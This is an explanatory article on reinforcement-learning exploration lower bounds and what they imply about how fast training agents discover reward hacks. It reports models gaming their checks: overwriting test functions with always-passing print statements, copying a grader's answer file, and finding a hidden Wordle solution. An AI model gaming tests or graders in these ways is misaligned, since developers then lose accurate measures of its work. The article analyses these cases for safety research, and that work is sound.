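# Exploration Lower Bounds and How Quickly Learning Agents Discover Reward Hacks

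## What a reward hack is and what it means to discover one

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to make highly rewarded behavior more frequent. A *reward hack*, or exploit, is a behavior that earns high measured reward without achieving what the task's designer intended. Training can only strengthen a hack that the program has already encountered. A large body of theory addresses how many trials a program needs to encounter a rare source of reward, and in the worst case the number is enormous. Whether that is reassuring about reward hacks depends on how programs find them in practice and on what counts as finding one.

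### States, actions and episodes

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. At each step the agent observes the *state* of the environment and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and may give the agent a reward. The agent's *policy* assigns a probability to each available action in every state. One attempt at the task, from start to final reward, is an *episode*, and its number of steps is the *horizon*, H. People who train language models usually say *rollout* instead of episode.

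The standard mathematical model of this is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) writes it as a tuple (S, A, T, I, R, γ). S and A are the sets of states and actions. T gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action, I gives the probability of each starting state, and R is the reward function. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain whatever matters from the past. The *value* J(π) of a policy π is the expected total discounted reward from following it.

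In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on programming problems. The state is the problem statement plus everything the model has written so far, an action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the transition appends that token to the text. At the end, the model receives a reward of 0.5 if the program compiles and a further 3 if it passes every test. Wu and Tang also gave the models write access to the function that runs the tests, though no prompt told the models to use it. A model can therefore get the full reward of 3.5 either by solving the problem or by a reward hack, which is to overwrite the tests with print statements that always succeed.

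The horizon H depends on what one counts as a step. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested agents that work by calling tools such as a command shell. One task was to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the task directory, noticed a file of answers meant for the grader, and copied them out in two calls. The same exploit takes many more steps if one counts tokens. Some lower bounds grow exponentially with H, so the choice of unit can determine whether a bound looks very large or trivial.

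### Proxy reward and intended goal

The designer of a coding task wants working programs, but the environment rewards the agent for passing tests. The reward that the agent trains on is the *proxy reward*. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and benchmark scores as a proxy for competence.

The learning algorithm receives only the proxy reward. When a rollout that overwrites a test earns 3.5, that number does not indicate that overwriting the test was illegitimate. The algorithm therefore treats a hack like any other high-reward behavior, and a theorem about how long it takes to find high-reward behavior applies to hacks unchanged. An algorithm that explores better, and so finds good solutions sooner, will also tend to find hacks sooner.

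Skalse and colleagues made the notion precise. A proxy and a true reward function are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. The owner values each clean room at one point, but the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen is worth 2 to the owner and scores 0 on the proxy, while cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both. A robot that switches from the first policy to the second increases its proxy reward but leaves the owner worse off. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

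Almost any proxy reward is hackable in theory, since it takes only one pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. That pair may include policies that no training run would ever visit, and the theorem doesn't show whether or when a learner will reach the bad policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy as reward hacking when its true reward falls below that of a reference policy. This definition works well for measuring damage but is awkward for determining when a model discovers a hack. Suppose a model overwrites the tests only on problems it could never have solved. Its true reward on those problems was zero before and remains zero, so the definition doesn't count this as reward hacking, even though the model has found the loophole.

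### How training strengthens what the agent tries

*Exploration* means trying behavior whose payoff the agent does not yet know. The algorithms in theoretical work can explore systematically by recording what they have tried and steering toward what they haven't. Ordinary language-model training keeps no such record. The model samples rollouts from its current policy, and any variety among them comes from chance.

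*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model must press colored buttons in the right three-press order. When the code was green-blue-red, the model got it right in 60% of samples before any training, and RL raised that to 100% within eight updates. When the code was red-red-green, groups of 256 samples contained no success, and the success rate stayed at zero. A learner that crossed off failed codes would have reached red-red-green eventually, but this model kept drawing from the same distribution. Because it never got a success to learn from, the experiment doesn't show that it was unable to learn the second code.

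The update rule determines what happens after a success. For each rollout, a *policy-gradient* method computes the change in the model's parameters that would make that rollout more probable. It then moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the rollout's *advantage*, which is its reward minus a baseline. A rollout whose reward is below the baseline has a negative advantage, so the update makes it less probable.

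*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a version that has become very common, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes the baseline from a *group* of rollouts on the same prompt. For a prompt x and rollouts y₁, …, y_G with rewards r₁, …, r_G, the core of the update to the parameters θ is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

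(The full algorithm also limits the size of each update and penalizes drift away from a reference model.)

With Wu and Tang's rewards, eight rollouts on a hard problem might all compile, with seven failing the tests and getting 0.5 and one overwriting the tests and getting 3.5. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.99, so the hack has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. The update makes the hack more likely on this prompt. If one of the seven had been a correct solution instead, the hack's advantage would have fallen to +1.73, and the correct solution would have had the same advantage because both earn 3.5.

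Now suppose that all eight compile and fail. Every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal, a point that *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) stresses. The same is true when every rollout succeeds. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) expresses this as a waiting time. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, a group of b rollouts contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^b − p^b. For p = 1/1,000 and b = 16, that is about 1.6%, so it takes on average about 63 groups, or a thousand rollouts, to get one group that changes the policy. In a real run, updates from other prompts may raise or lower p in the meantime.

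### First hit, take-off and onset

When researchers write that a model "discovered" a hack, they may mean any of three moments, which can be far apart in a single run.

The *first hit* is the first episode in which the agent performs the exploit and collects the reward for it. A failed attempt doesn't count. Wu and Tang's models tried to rewrite the tests from the first training step, but most of the early attempts failed because the rewritten tests still contained checks that the models' own code could not pass. If a successful exploit has a constant probability p per episode, called its *base rate*, the first hit takes 1/p episodes on average. Exploration bounds apply most directly to the first hit, because in a problem with one hidden reward, an agent can't identify the best policy until it has seen that reward or ruled out nearly everything else.

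*Take-off* is the point from which training keeps raising the frequency of the behavior. A first success does not guarantee take-off, because it changes the policy only slightly and later updates that reward more familiar behavior can undo the change. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues studied this in a puzzle world where a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the agent has to switch to another. They count a run as having taken off when the model learns to switch for more than half of nine test rules. Where switching was rarest at the start, training made it even rarer, although it was the better choice.

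Something like take-off can happen without training, inside a model's working memory. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played ten games of Wordle in a row and kept a memory from game to game, with the solution hidden where they could find it. They often needed several games to find the first hack, but almost always hacked again after that.

*Onset* is the first training step at which the share of hacking rollouts passes a stated threshold. It is the easiest of the three to read off a training log, but researchers disagree about the threshold. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) sets it at half of all rollouts. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) sets it at a quarter, and counts a rollout as a hack when its proxy reward is at least 0.8 and its true reward is below 0.1. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating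 Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses no fixed share. It classes a model as reward hacking once exploiting responses outnumber correct ones, so a weak model that solves 12% of its problems could meet the criterion with hacks in 13% of its rollouts.

The threshold can change the reported date considerably. Suppose that after take-off each training step multiplies the odds of a hack by 1.2, starting from 1 in 10,000. The share of hacks passes 2% after about 30 steps, 25% after about 45 and 50% after about 51. Real curves are less smooth. Deng and colleagues also found that repeated runs of one recipe reach onset at different steps, so they try to predict a distribution of onset times rather than a single date.

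### Trials and hours

Lower bounds set a minimum number of episodes but don't limit how many an agent can run at once, so more hardware reduces the time needed without changing that minimum. The data behind *SimHack* include more than 19.3 million rollouts, produced in roughly 9,000 GPU-hours, or a little over 2,000 rollouts per GPU-hour. At that speed, an exploit with a base rate of one in a million would take about 470 GPU-hours to appear for the first time, on average, which is almost three weeks on one GPU or about half an hour on a thousand. These were small models writing short programs, and an agent that works for hours on each task produces far fewer rollouts.

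Parallel hardware helps most with the first hit. Take-off and onset need sequential updates, because each new batch has to come from the policy that the last update produced. Training steps are also an unreliable unit for comparing runs. Deng and colleagues found that raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 64 can bring onset at an earlier step. But with the number of prompts held fixed, a step at 64 contains four times as many trials as a step at 16.

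### Why the count matters

Current models cheat, some of them often. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a benchmark of 25 scenarios in which an agent can cheat at an ordinary task. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are for finished models, so they don't show when a model discovered a hack. A low rate may mean that a model never found hacks in training, or that it found them and its developer then trained it not to use them.

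A developer about to start a training run needs to know whether the agent will find the remaining loopholes before the run ends. If discovery is fast, developers have to close or monitor every loophole, but if it has to be slow, they can tolerate rare ones. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* gives the reasoning for tolerating them: if hacks are so improbable that a run's completions are very unlikely to include even one, the run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker. Such a small probability is hard to measure because a great many different strings of text can amount to a hack.

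Exploration theory seems to support the reassuring view that learning agents discover reward hacks slowly. There are proofs that on some problems every algorithm needs an enormous number of trials, measured either by the episodes needed to output a near-best policy (PAC sample complexity) or by the reward lost while learning (regret).

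## Worst-case lower bounds on exploration

### Finding the better slot machine

Most of these proofs build on a small problem called the *multi-armed bandit*. Each episode is a single choice among K options, or arms. The agent pulls an arm and receives a reward of 1 or 0, with a probability that depends only on the arm. Suppose that K − 1 of the arms give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, the remaining arm does so with probability 1/2 + ε, and the agent doesn't know which arm that is.

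A lower bound on the number of pulls must hold for every possible algorithm, so a proof can't check algorithms one by one. Proofs usually use a *change of measure* instead, which compares two problems that look nearly alike but have different right answers. The proof shows that no algorithm can do well on both until it has gathered enough data to tell them apart.

*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) gives a compact version with two arms. For example, suppose arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.55 in both problems, while arm 2 does so with probability 0.5 in problem X and 0.6 in problem Y. Arm 2 is then the worse arm in X and the better arm in Y. Suppose also that an algorithm facing X has a 90% chance of never pulling arm 2 more than ten times. A pull of arm 2 that gives no reward has probability 0.5 in X and 0.4 in Y, and every other outcome is at least as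 likely in Y as in X. Switching from X to Y therefore reduces the probability of any given record of pulls and rewards by at most a fifth for each pull of arm 2. The same algorithm facing Y therefore has at least a 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ chance, or almost 10%, of permanently abandoning the better arm after at most ten pulls.

The factor of 0.8 assumes the worst luck on every pull. On average, a pull provides much less evidence, and this average produces the 1/ε² in the bounds. The standard measure of this average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the expected logarithm of the ratio between a result's probabilities in the two problems. For an arm that gives a reward with probability 1/2 in one problem and 1/2 + ε in the other, the divergence is at most 4ε² per pull (for ε up to 1/4). If ε shrinks by a factor of ten, each pull provides about a hundredth of the evidence.

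Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, turn this into a bound for full reinforcement learning problems, and their argument is easiest to follow on the plain bandit. Start from a reference problem in which all K arms pay half the time. Then make K variants, where in variant i only arm i pays with probability 1/2 + ε. Require that in every variant the algorithm names the good arm with probability at least 1 − δ. Let Nᵢ be the number of times it pulls arm i, and let qᵢ be the probability that it names arm i in the reference problem. The reference problem and variant i differ only when the agent pulls arm i, so all the evidence between them has to come from those pulls:

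$$4\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_0[N_i] \;\ge\; (1-q_i)\log\frac{1}{\delta}-\log 2 .$$

Here 𝔼₀ is the average over runs on the reference problem, and the logarithms are natural. The algorithm names only one arm, so the qᵢ sum to at most 1. Adding up the inequalities for all K arms gives, for K ≥ 4 and δ ≤ 1/16,

$$\mathbb{E}_0[\text{total pulls}] \;\ge\; \frac{K}{8\,\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

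With ten arms, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 375 pulls. With ε = 0.01 it is about 37,000.

The bound multiplies the number of options, K, by the number of trials needed to judge each one, and for many reward hacks that second number is small. In Wu and Tang's environment, overwriting the tests earned seven times as much reward as failing them, a difference that doesn't take hundreds of trials to detect. In the extreme case where the good arm always gives a reward and the others never do, one pull is enough to judge each arm, and an agent that tries them in random order finds the good one after (K + 1)/2 pulls on average. The search can therefore still be long if K is large.

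### Many bandits in one environment

Suppose an episodic problem has S states, A actions and horizon H. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the total reward for an episode is between 0 and H. The PAC sample complexity is the number of episodes an algorithm needs to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best.

Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a hard instance from many bandit problems. The first step sends the agent to one of many states at random, whatever it does. There it picks an action, which leads either to a good state that gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step or to a bad state that gives no reward. Most actions are equally likely to lead to either. One known action is slightly more likely to lead to the good state, and each state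 may have an unknown action that is better still. What the agent learns in one state doesn't help it in another, so it has to solve a large share of the bandits to have a good policy on average.

The size of the bound follows from the bandit result. Reaching the good state is worth about H, so a loss of ε in total reward corresponds to a difference of only about ε/H in the probability of getting there. Putting ε/H in place of ε gives about AH²/ε² visits to each state. An episode visits only one of roughly S states, so the total is of order

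$$\frac{SAH^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Dann and Brunskill's theorem allows only a range of δ over which the logarithm barely changes, and it covers only algorithms that output a deterministic policy. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues later proved the bound without either limitation.

The bound grows by another factor of H if the environment's dynamics can change from one step to the next, for instance if a door opens only at step 7. Dann and colleagues stated this version, of order SAH³/ε², and Darwiche Domingues and colleagues proved it in full. In their construction, the agent starts in a waiting state, where it can stay for up to about a third of the episode. When it leaves, it walks down a branching tree of states and picks an action at the end of a branch. Every choice leads to the good state half the time, except for one combination of departure time, branch and action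 that leads there slightly more often. The environment therefore behaves like a bandit with about HSA arms.

Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, proved a lower bound of the same form, SAH³/ε² · log(1/δ), even for a learner that can sample any action in any state at any step without first having to reach that state. Their bound counts single transitions, and each episode contains H of them.

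This line of work goes back to Fiechter, who brought the PAC framework to reinforcement learning in 1994. In his 2003 thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade counted the time steps at which an agent fails to act near-optimally, rather than the episodes before it outputs a policy. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) proved a lower bound of order SA/ε² · log(S/δ) on that count in problems with discounted rewards, and their hard instances inspired Dann and Brunskill's.

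An example with 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 shows how much the constants matter. It has 344 states, which exactly fill the tree in Darwiche Domingues and colleagues' proof. Without constants, the H² formula gives about 6.6 million episodes and the H³ formula about 132 million. The theorem itself has a constant of 1/3456 in front, so it guarantees only that some problem of this size needs at least 38,000 episodes. The formulas are better read as growth rates, with the number of episodes doubling when the number of states doubles and quadrupling when ε is halved.

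These bounds also describe the hardest problem of a given size. Every algorithm needs this long on some environment with S states and A actions, but other environments of the same size can be much easier. Bounds tailored to the individual problem quantify this difference.

On the hardest problems, known algorithms come close to the lower bounds. Dann and Brunskill's algorithm needs at most about S²AH²/ε² · log(1/δ) episodes, up to further logarithms, which is only a factor of S above their lower bound. It keeps a range of plausible probabilities for every transition and plans as if the most favorable values in that range were true. The range is wide for actions it has rarely tried, so the algorithm rates them highly until the data show otherwise. This approach, called *optimism*, is the standard way to direct exploration. As long as an agent can keep a table of its states, the number of episodes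 it needs is polynomial in S, A and H, and becomes enormous only if S does.

### Counting lost reward instead

Regret measures the same difficulty in units of reward. It is the gap between the best policy's expected reward and that of the policy the agent used in each episode, summed over T episodes.

In a bandit with K arms and T pulls, an agent can't reliably detect an advantage much smaller than √(K/T). If it misses an advantage of that size on all T pulls, it loses about √(KT) in total reward, which is where the lower bound comes from. With enough pulls, a learner can make its average loss per pull as small as it likes, but its worst-case total loss still grows with the square root of T.

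The best-known version for reinforcement learning is the bound of Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), of order √(DSAT). It applies to an agent that acts forever without resets, and T is the number of actions. D is the *diameter* of the environment, the average number of steps the fastest policy takes to travel between the two states that are farthest apart. The episodic bound is of order √(H³SAT), where T is the number of episodes, so the agent takes HT actions in total. Substituting H for D and HT for T in the first bound gives √(H²SAT). The episodic bound is larger by a factor of √H because it allows the dynamics to change with the step. Jin and colleagues sketched the episodic bound in 2018, and Darwiche Domingues and colleagues later proved it in full.

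In the example with 344 states, the average loss per episode is √(H³SAT)/T, again ignoring constants. It falls to 0.5 after about 44 million episodes. The PAC figure of 132 million is about three times larger because it includes a factor of log(1/δ) ≈ 3.

The two measures require different behavior, though. Dann and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee both a finite PAC bound for small ε and an expected regret that grows more slowly than T, even when the only problems are two-armed bandits. If an algorithm has any chance of abandoning arm 2 forever in problem X, it also has some chance of doing so in problem Y, where it then loses a fixed amount on every later pull. To keep regret low, it has to return to every arm infinitely often. If one of the arms is an exploit, a low-regret agent will eventually pull it, however bad it looked at first. An agent that only has to satisfy a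 PAC bound may stop exploring once its policy is good enough.

### A lock with 4 actions and 20 steps

So far the agent has had to detect small differences through noise. A *combination lock* has no noise, so the only difficulty is search. For example, a lock might have 20 positions in a row, with 4 actions at each. One action moves the agent to the next position, and the other three lead to a dead end where it stays until the episode ends. The agent earns a reward of 1 if all 20 actions are right and 0 otherwise.

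An agent that picks its actions uniformly at random opens the lock with probability (1/4)²⁰ per episode, so it needs 4²⁰ episodes on average, or about 1.1 trillion, to open it for the first time. At the rate of roughly 2,000 rollouts per GPU-hour in Deng and colleagues' data, that would take more than 500 million GPU-hours.

An agent with a table recognizes which position it is in and records what each action did there. It repeats the actions that worked until it reaches a position with an untested action, then tries that action. Each episode tests at least one new pair of position and action. There are 20 × 4 = 80 such pairs, so the agent opens the lock within 80 episodes. (61 are enough, because at most three actions per position can fail.) At the same speed, that takes a little over two minutes on one GPU.

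Nearly all of the saving over the random agent comes from recognizing intermediate states. An agent that sees that it is at position 8 knows that its first seven actions were right, although it has earned no reward, so it can search for the eighth action separately. It then has 4 + 4 + … + 4 possibilities to try instead of 4 × 4 × … × 4. Memory alone helps very little. An agent that remembers every 20-action code it has tried and never repeats one, but can't see its position, learns from each episode only whether the whole code was right. It needs about 550 billion episodes on average, half as many as the random agent.

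Popular exploration methods don't make use of this. In *ε-greedy* exploration, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one otherwise (this ε is unrelated to the accuracy ε). *Boltzmann* exploration chooses each action with a probability that rises with its estimated value. Before the first reward on the lock, every action has the same estimate, so under either method the agent behaves much like the random agent. Wen and Van Roy (2013) note in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* that both methods can take time exponential in the horizon or the number of states. Their own algorithm is optimistic, and in a deterministic environment the number of episodes in which it acts suboptimally is at most the *eluder dimension*, roughly the length of the longest list of state–action pairs in which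 no value can be worked out from the earlier ones. For a table, this is the number of entries, which is 80 for the lock's positions.

Ordinary language-model training resembles the random agent more than the agent with the table, but it starts from a policy that is far from uniform, which can completely change the calculation.

### When states never repeat

The agent with the table needs to recognize a state when it returns to it. If each position on the lock showed a new random picture on every visit, the table would treat every picture as a new state. Records from earlier episodes would then be useless unless the agent could work out which pictures belong to the same position. Many of the older exponential lower bounds rely on unstructured problems of this kind.

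The same thing happens if every sequence of actions leads to its own state. The environment is then a tree with Aᴴ endings, and if only one of them gives a reward, an agent can do no better than check them one by one. Kearns, Mansour and Ng showed in 2002 that with an unlimited number of states, a planner may need on the order of Aᴴ queries to a simulator just to choose a good first action. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues obtain a related result from their own construction. When the state space is too large for the horizon, A^(H/3−2) replaces the S in their PAC bound, so the bound stops growing with S but is exponential in H. For 4 actions and 60 steps, that term is about 69 billion.

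Language models fit this description if one takes the definitions literally. The state is all the text so far, so two different sequences of tokens never lead to the same state, and a model that kept a separate table entry for each text would hardly ever see the same entry twice. Actual models generalize, so what they learn from one text changes how they continue similar ones. The lower bounds for tables don't apply to a learner that generalizes well, and theorists have asked how much good generalization helps.

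### Good features and exponential bounds

The cleanest form of the question uses linear functions. Let q\*(s, a) be the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Suppose that someone gives the learner d numbers, or *features*, for every state and action, written as a vector φ(s, a), and promises that

$$q^*(s,a)=\langle \varphi(s,a),\theta^*\rangle$$

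for some unknown vector θ\*. However many states there are, the learner has only d unknown numbers to find. If it could observe q\* exactly at d suitable state–action pairs, it could solve for θ\* with school algebra.

The learner can't observe q\*, though, because an action's value depends on optimal behavior afterwards, which is what the learner is trying to find. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that any planner that reliably picks good actions needs at least min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2ᴴ)) queries in the worst case, where Ω hides constants. The planner may query a simulator at any state and action, so the bound also holds for an ordinary agent, which has to play every episode from the start.

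The proof relies on the fact that a d-dimensional space has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular vectors, though only d exactly perpendicular ones. Weisz and colleagues assign each action one of these nearly perpendicular vectors and point θ\* along the vector of one secret action. The other actions are almost perpendicular to θ\*, so their values are all close to zero and give almost no information about which action is the secret one. Taking the secret action ends the game with a reward, and any other action leads one level deeper into a tree. At the last level, the actions differ by exponentially small amounts, which are hard to detect because the rewards are noisy. The differences grow by a constant factor with every level back toward the start, until at the first step the secret action is better than the rest by at least 1/4. A planner needs exponentially many queries whether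 it tries to guess the secret action among exponentially many or to measure the exponentially small differences at the last level.

The exponential lower bound depends on noise. In a fully deterministic system with linear values, Wen and Van Roy's method acts suboptimally in at most d episodes. Weisz and colleagues' environment is also deterministic except for the rewards at the last step, and that noise is enough to raise the number of suboptimal episodes from at most d to exponentially many.

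The construction relies on exponentially small differences between actions, which real tasks may not have. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) proves that an agent without a simulator still needs 2^Ω(min(d,H)) samples even when the best action in every state beats every worse one by at least a fixed amount, 1/24 in the paper's example. With a simulator, this fixed gap makes the problem tractable, as Du and colleagues showed in 2019.

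The environment is a "leaking complete graph". From almost any state, the agent can try to move to almost any other, but at every step it has at least an even chance of falling into a terminal state instead. The agent can learn about the secret best action only by taking it or by surviving to the last step. With 20 steps, it survives less than once in 500,000 episodes. A simulator helps because it lets the agent start at the last step and work backward.

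Wang and colleagues' proof, like Weisz and colleagues' of 2020, needs a number of actions that is exponential in d, which seems artificial. With the constants that Wang and colleagues use, this number grows slowly at first, so 1,000 features allow only 32 actions, although 10,000 allow about 10¹⁵. Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, then showed that far fewer actions are enough. The number of samples needed is exponential in the smaller of d^(1/4) and √H once the number of actions reaches that same quantity. Splitting each choice among A actions into log₂A yes-or-no choices does not generally avoid this bound, because the half-finished choices are new states that need features of their own, and the theorem rules out any general way of supplying those features while keeping their number small.

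| What the learner knows | How it gets data | Number of actions | Trials in the worst case | Result from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear values, nothing random | Episodes from the start | Any | At most d suboptimal episodes | Wen and Van Roy |
| Linear values | Simulator | Exponential in d or H | Exponential | Weisz and colleagues, 2020 |
| Linear values, clear best action | Simulator | Any | Polynomial | Du and colleagues, 2019 |
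| Linear values, clear best action | Episodes from the start | Exponential in d | Exponential | Wang and colleagues |
| Linear values, random rewards only | Simulator | At least min(d^(1/4), √H) | Exponential | Weisz and colleagues, 2021 |
| Linear values, random rewards only | Simulator | Fixed | Polynomial, with A in the exponent | Weisz and colleagues, 2021 |

Further assumptions can reduce the number of samples needed to a polynomial. For example, it is enough for the value of every policy, not only the best one, to be linear in the features, or for the features to describe the environment's transitions. Wang and colleagues proved that a clear best action together with a "low variance" condition also suffices. Roughly, the condition requires a policy's shortfall to be spread over the states it visits rather than concentrated in a few rare ones. The combination lock violates it badly.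 Under random play, almost every late step takes place in the dead end, where the choice of action no longer matters, and the entire shortfall comes from positions that the agent almost never reaches. A rare, high-reward exploit can violate the condition in the same way. Good features for the optimal values don't remove the exponential bound on their own, because the learner still has to reach the states where it can observe those values.

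## What the worst-case bounds do and do not say about a particular exploit

A developer who suspects that a training environment has a loophole can't conclude from these theorems, although they are correct, that the agent will take a very long time to find it.

### Every algorithm has a hard environment

Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove in their PAC theorem that for every algorithm that is reliable on all environments, there is an environment of a given size on which it needs at least a certain number of episodes. The hard environment can be different for each algorithm. The developer would instead like a guarantee that every algorithm is slow in one fixed environment.

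A worst-case lower bound does not hold for every algorithm in a single environment, even for the combination lock with 20 positions and 4 actions. For each of the 4²⁰ codes, there is an algorithm that tries that code first and so opens that lock in the first episode. The same algorithm does badly on nearly all other locks, but an agent in a particular environment only has to open one. A lower bound for a single environment therefore has to restrict the algorithms, usually to those that would also succeed in many other environments.

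In the proof, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues count the episodes in a reference environment where all choices are equally good. The algorithm takes so long there because it can't stop until it has ruled out a slight advantage for each of roughly HSA combinations of step, state and action. An agent that stumbles on a reward hack and gets rewarded for it doesn't have to rule anything out.

Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023), in *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two environments of the same size. One is a tree with a single trajectory whose rewards are all much higher than those anywhere else, and a few episodes should be enough to identify it. In the other, every action gives the same reward, but the agent doesn't know this and has to estimate the value of every policy before it can stop. The same worst-case bound covers both.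 (The first environment is easy partly because the good trajectory pays at every step. A hack that pays only at the end of the episode leaves no such trail.)

Li and Cheung (2026), in *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback*, put numbers on the difference between finding something and ruling it out. Their agent receives a threshold μ₀ and must either output a policy whose expected reward reaches it or declare that none exists. Let V\* be the expected reward of the best policy. If V\* is above the threshold, their algorithm looks for a promising candidate and then replays it until the evidence is strong enough. The part of its cost that depends on the required confidence is at most of order

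$$\frac{H^2}{(V^*-\mu_0)^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

which doesn't contain S or A. If V\* is below the threshold, there are environments on which every reliable algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{HSA}{(\mu_0-V^*)^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

episodes, because it has to check every action in every state at every step. For the earlier example with 344 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, H² is 400 and HSA is 27,520, so at equal distance from the threshold the second expression is about 69 times larger. The agent still has to find its candidate, and in the worst case the cost of that search does grow with S and A. But once an agent has an exploit, confirming that it works is cheap, whereas a developer who wants to certify by trial and error that no policy scores above some level has to pay the larger price.

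### Upper bounds as a guarantee of discovery

The algorithms that nearly match the lower bounds have guarantees that also apply to exploits. One of them, BPI-UCBVI, from *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (2020), needs on the order of SAH³/ε² · log(1/δ) episodes, up to further logarithms.

Call a policy honest if it never uses the exploit, and suppose that the best policy overall beats every honest policy by more than ε. Write V for expected proxy reward, V\* for its maximum and π̂ for the policy that the algorithm outputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

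$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;V^*-\varepsilon \qquad\text{(the PAC guarantee)}$$

$$V^*-\varepsilon\;>\;\max_{\pi\ \text{honest}}V(\pi) \qquad\text{(the exploit's advantage)}$$

and so π̂ uses the exploit. Up to constants and logarithms, the same formula is a minimum for the worst environment and a maximum for all environments. In the example with 344 states, it gives about 132 million episodes for an exploit worth slightly more than 0.5 out of a possible 20, and about 1.3 million for one worth slightly more than 5.

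The argument applies only if the exploit earns more than every honest policy, including policies that no learner would find soon. In Wu and Tang's programming environment, overwriting the tests earns no more than a correct program does, so the argument doesn't show that a learner must find the hack on any problem that has an honest solution. It would show this if a mistake in the tests made them impossible to pass honestly.

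The guarantee is also polynomial in S, so it is little help for a language model, which has an enormous number of possible states. Ordinary policy-gradient training has no PAC guarantee at all. The argument therefore can't predict when a language model will find a hack, but it does show that a table-based learner can't be both efficient in the PAC sense and slow to find every valuable exploit.

### Large payoffs and rarely visited states

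In a bandit, a large payoff takes few trials to detect. Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022), in *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs*, extend this to longer episodes. In their setting, actions have predictable effects but rewards are noisy. The *return gap* of an action in a given state and step is the difference between the best possible total reward and the best total reward among policies that take that action there. Apart from an adjustment for the best choice itself, any reliable algorithm must try the action on average at least

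$$\frac{\sigma^2\log(1/4\delta)}{4\max(\text{gap},\varepsilon)^2}$$

times, where σ² is the variance of the noise. With σ = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε below 0.1, an action with a gap of 0.1 needs at least 40 trials. Now add an exploit that raises the best total reward by 3. The gap of every such action that doesn't lead to the exploit rises to 3.1, and the bound falls to about 0.04 trials. A large exploit makes the whole problem easier, because the agent no longer has to compare mediocre options with one another.

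If the rewards are also noiseless, the agent only has to map the environment. Tirinzoni and colleagues point out that this takes at most SAH episodes, which is 27,520 in the running example, far below 132 million.

The remaining difficulty is getting to the right state. If the agent's policy reaches a state with probability w per episode, the roughly 1/Δ² visits needed to distinguish two actions whose values differ by Δ take about

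$$\frac{1}{w\,\Delta^2}$$

episodes. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Beyond No Regret*, build a measure of difficulty for individual environments out of terms like this one. For an exploit with an unmistakable payoff, the Δ² hardly matters and the wait is close to 1/w.

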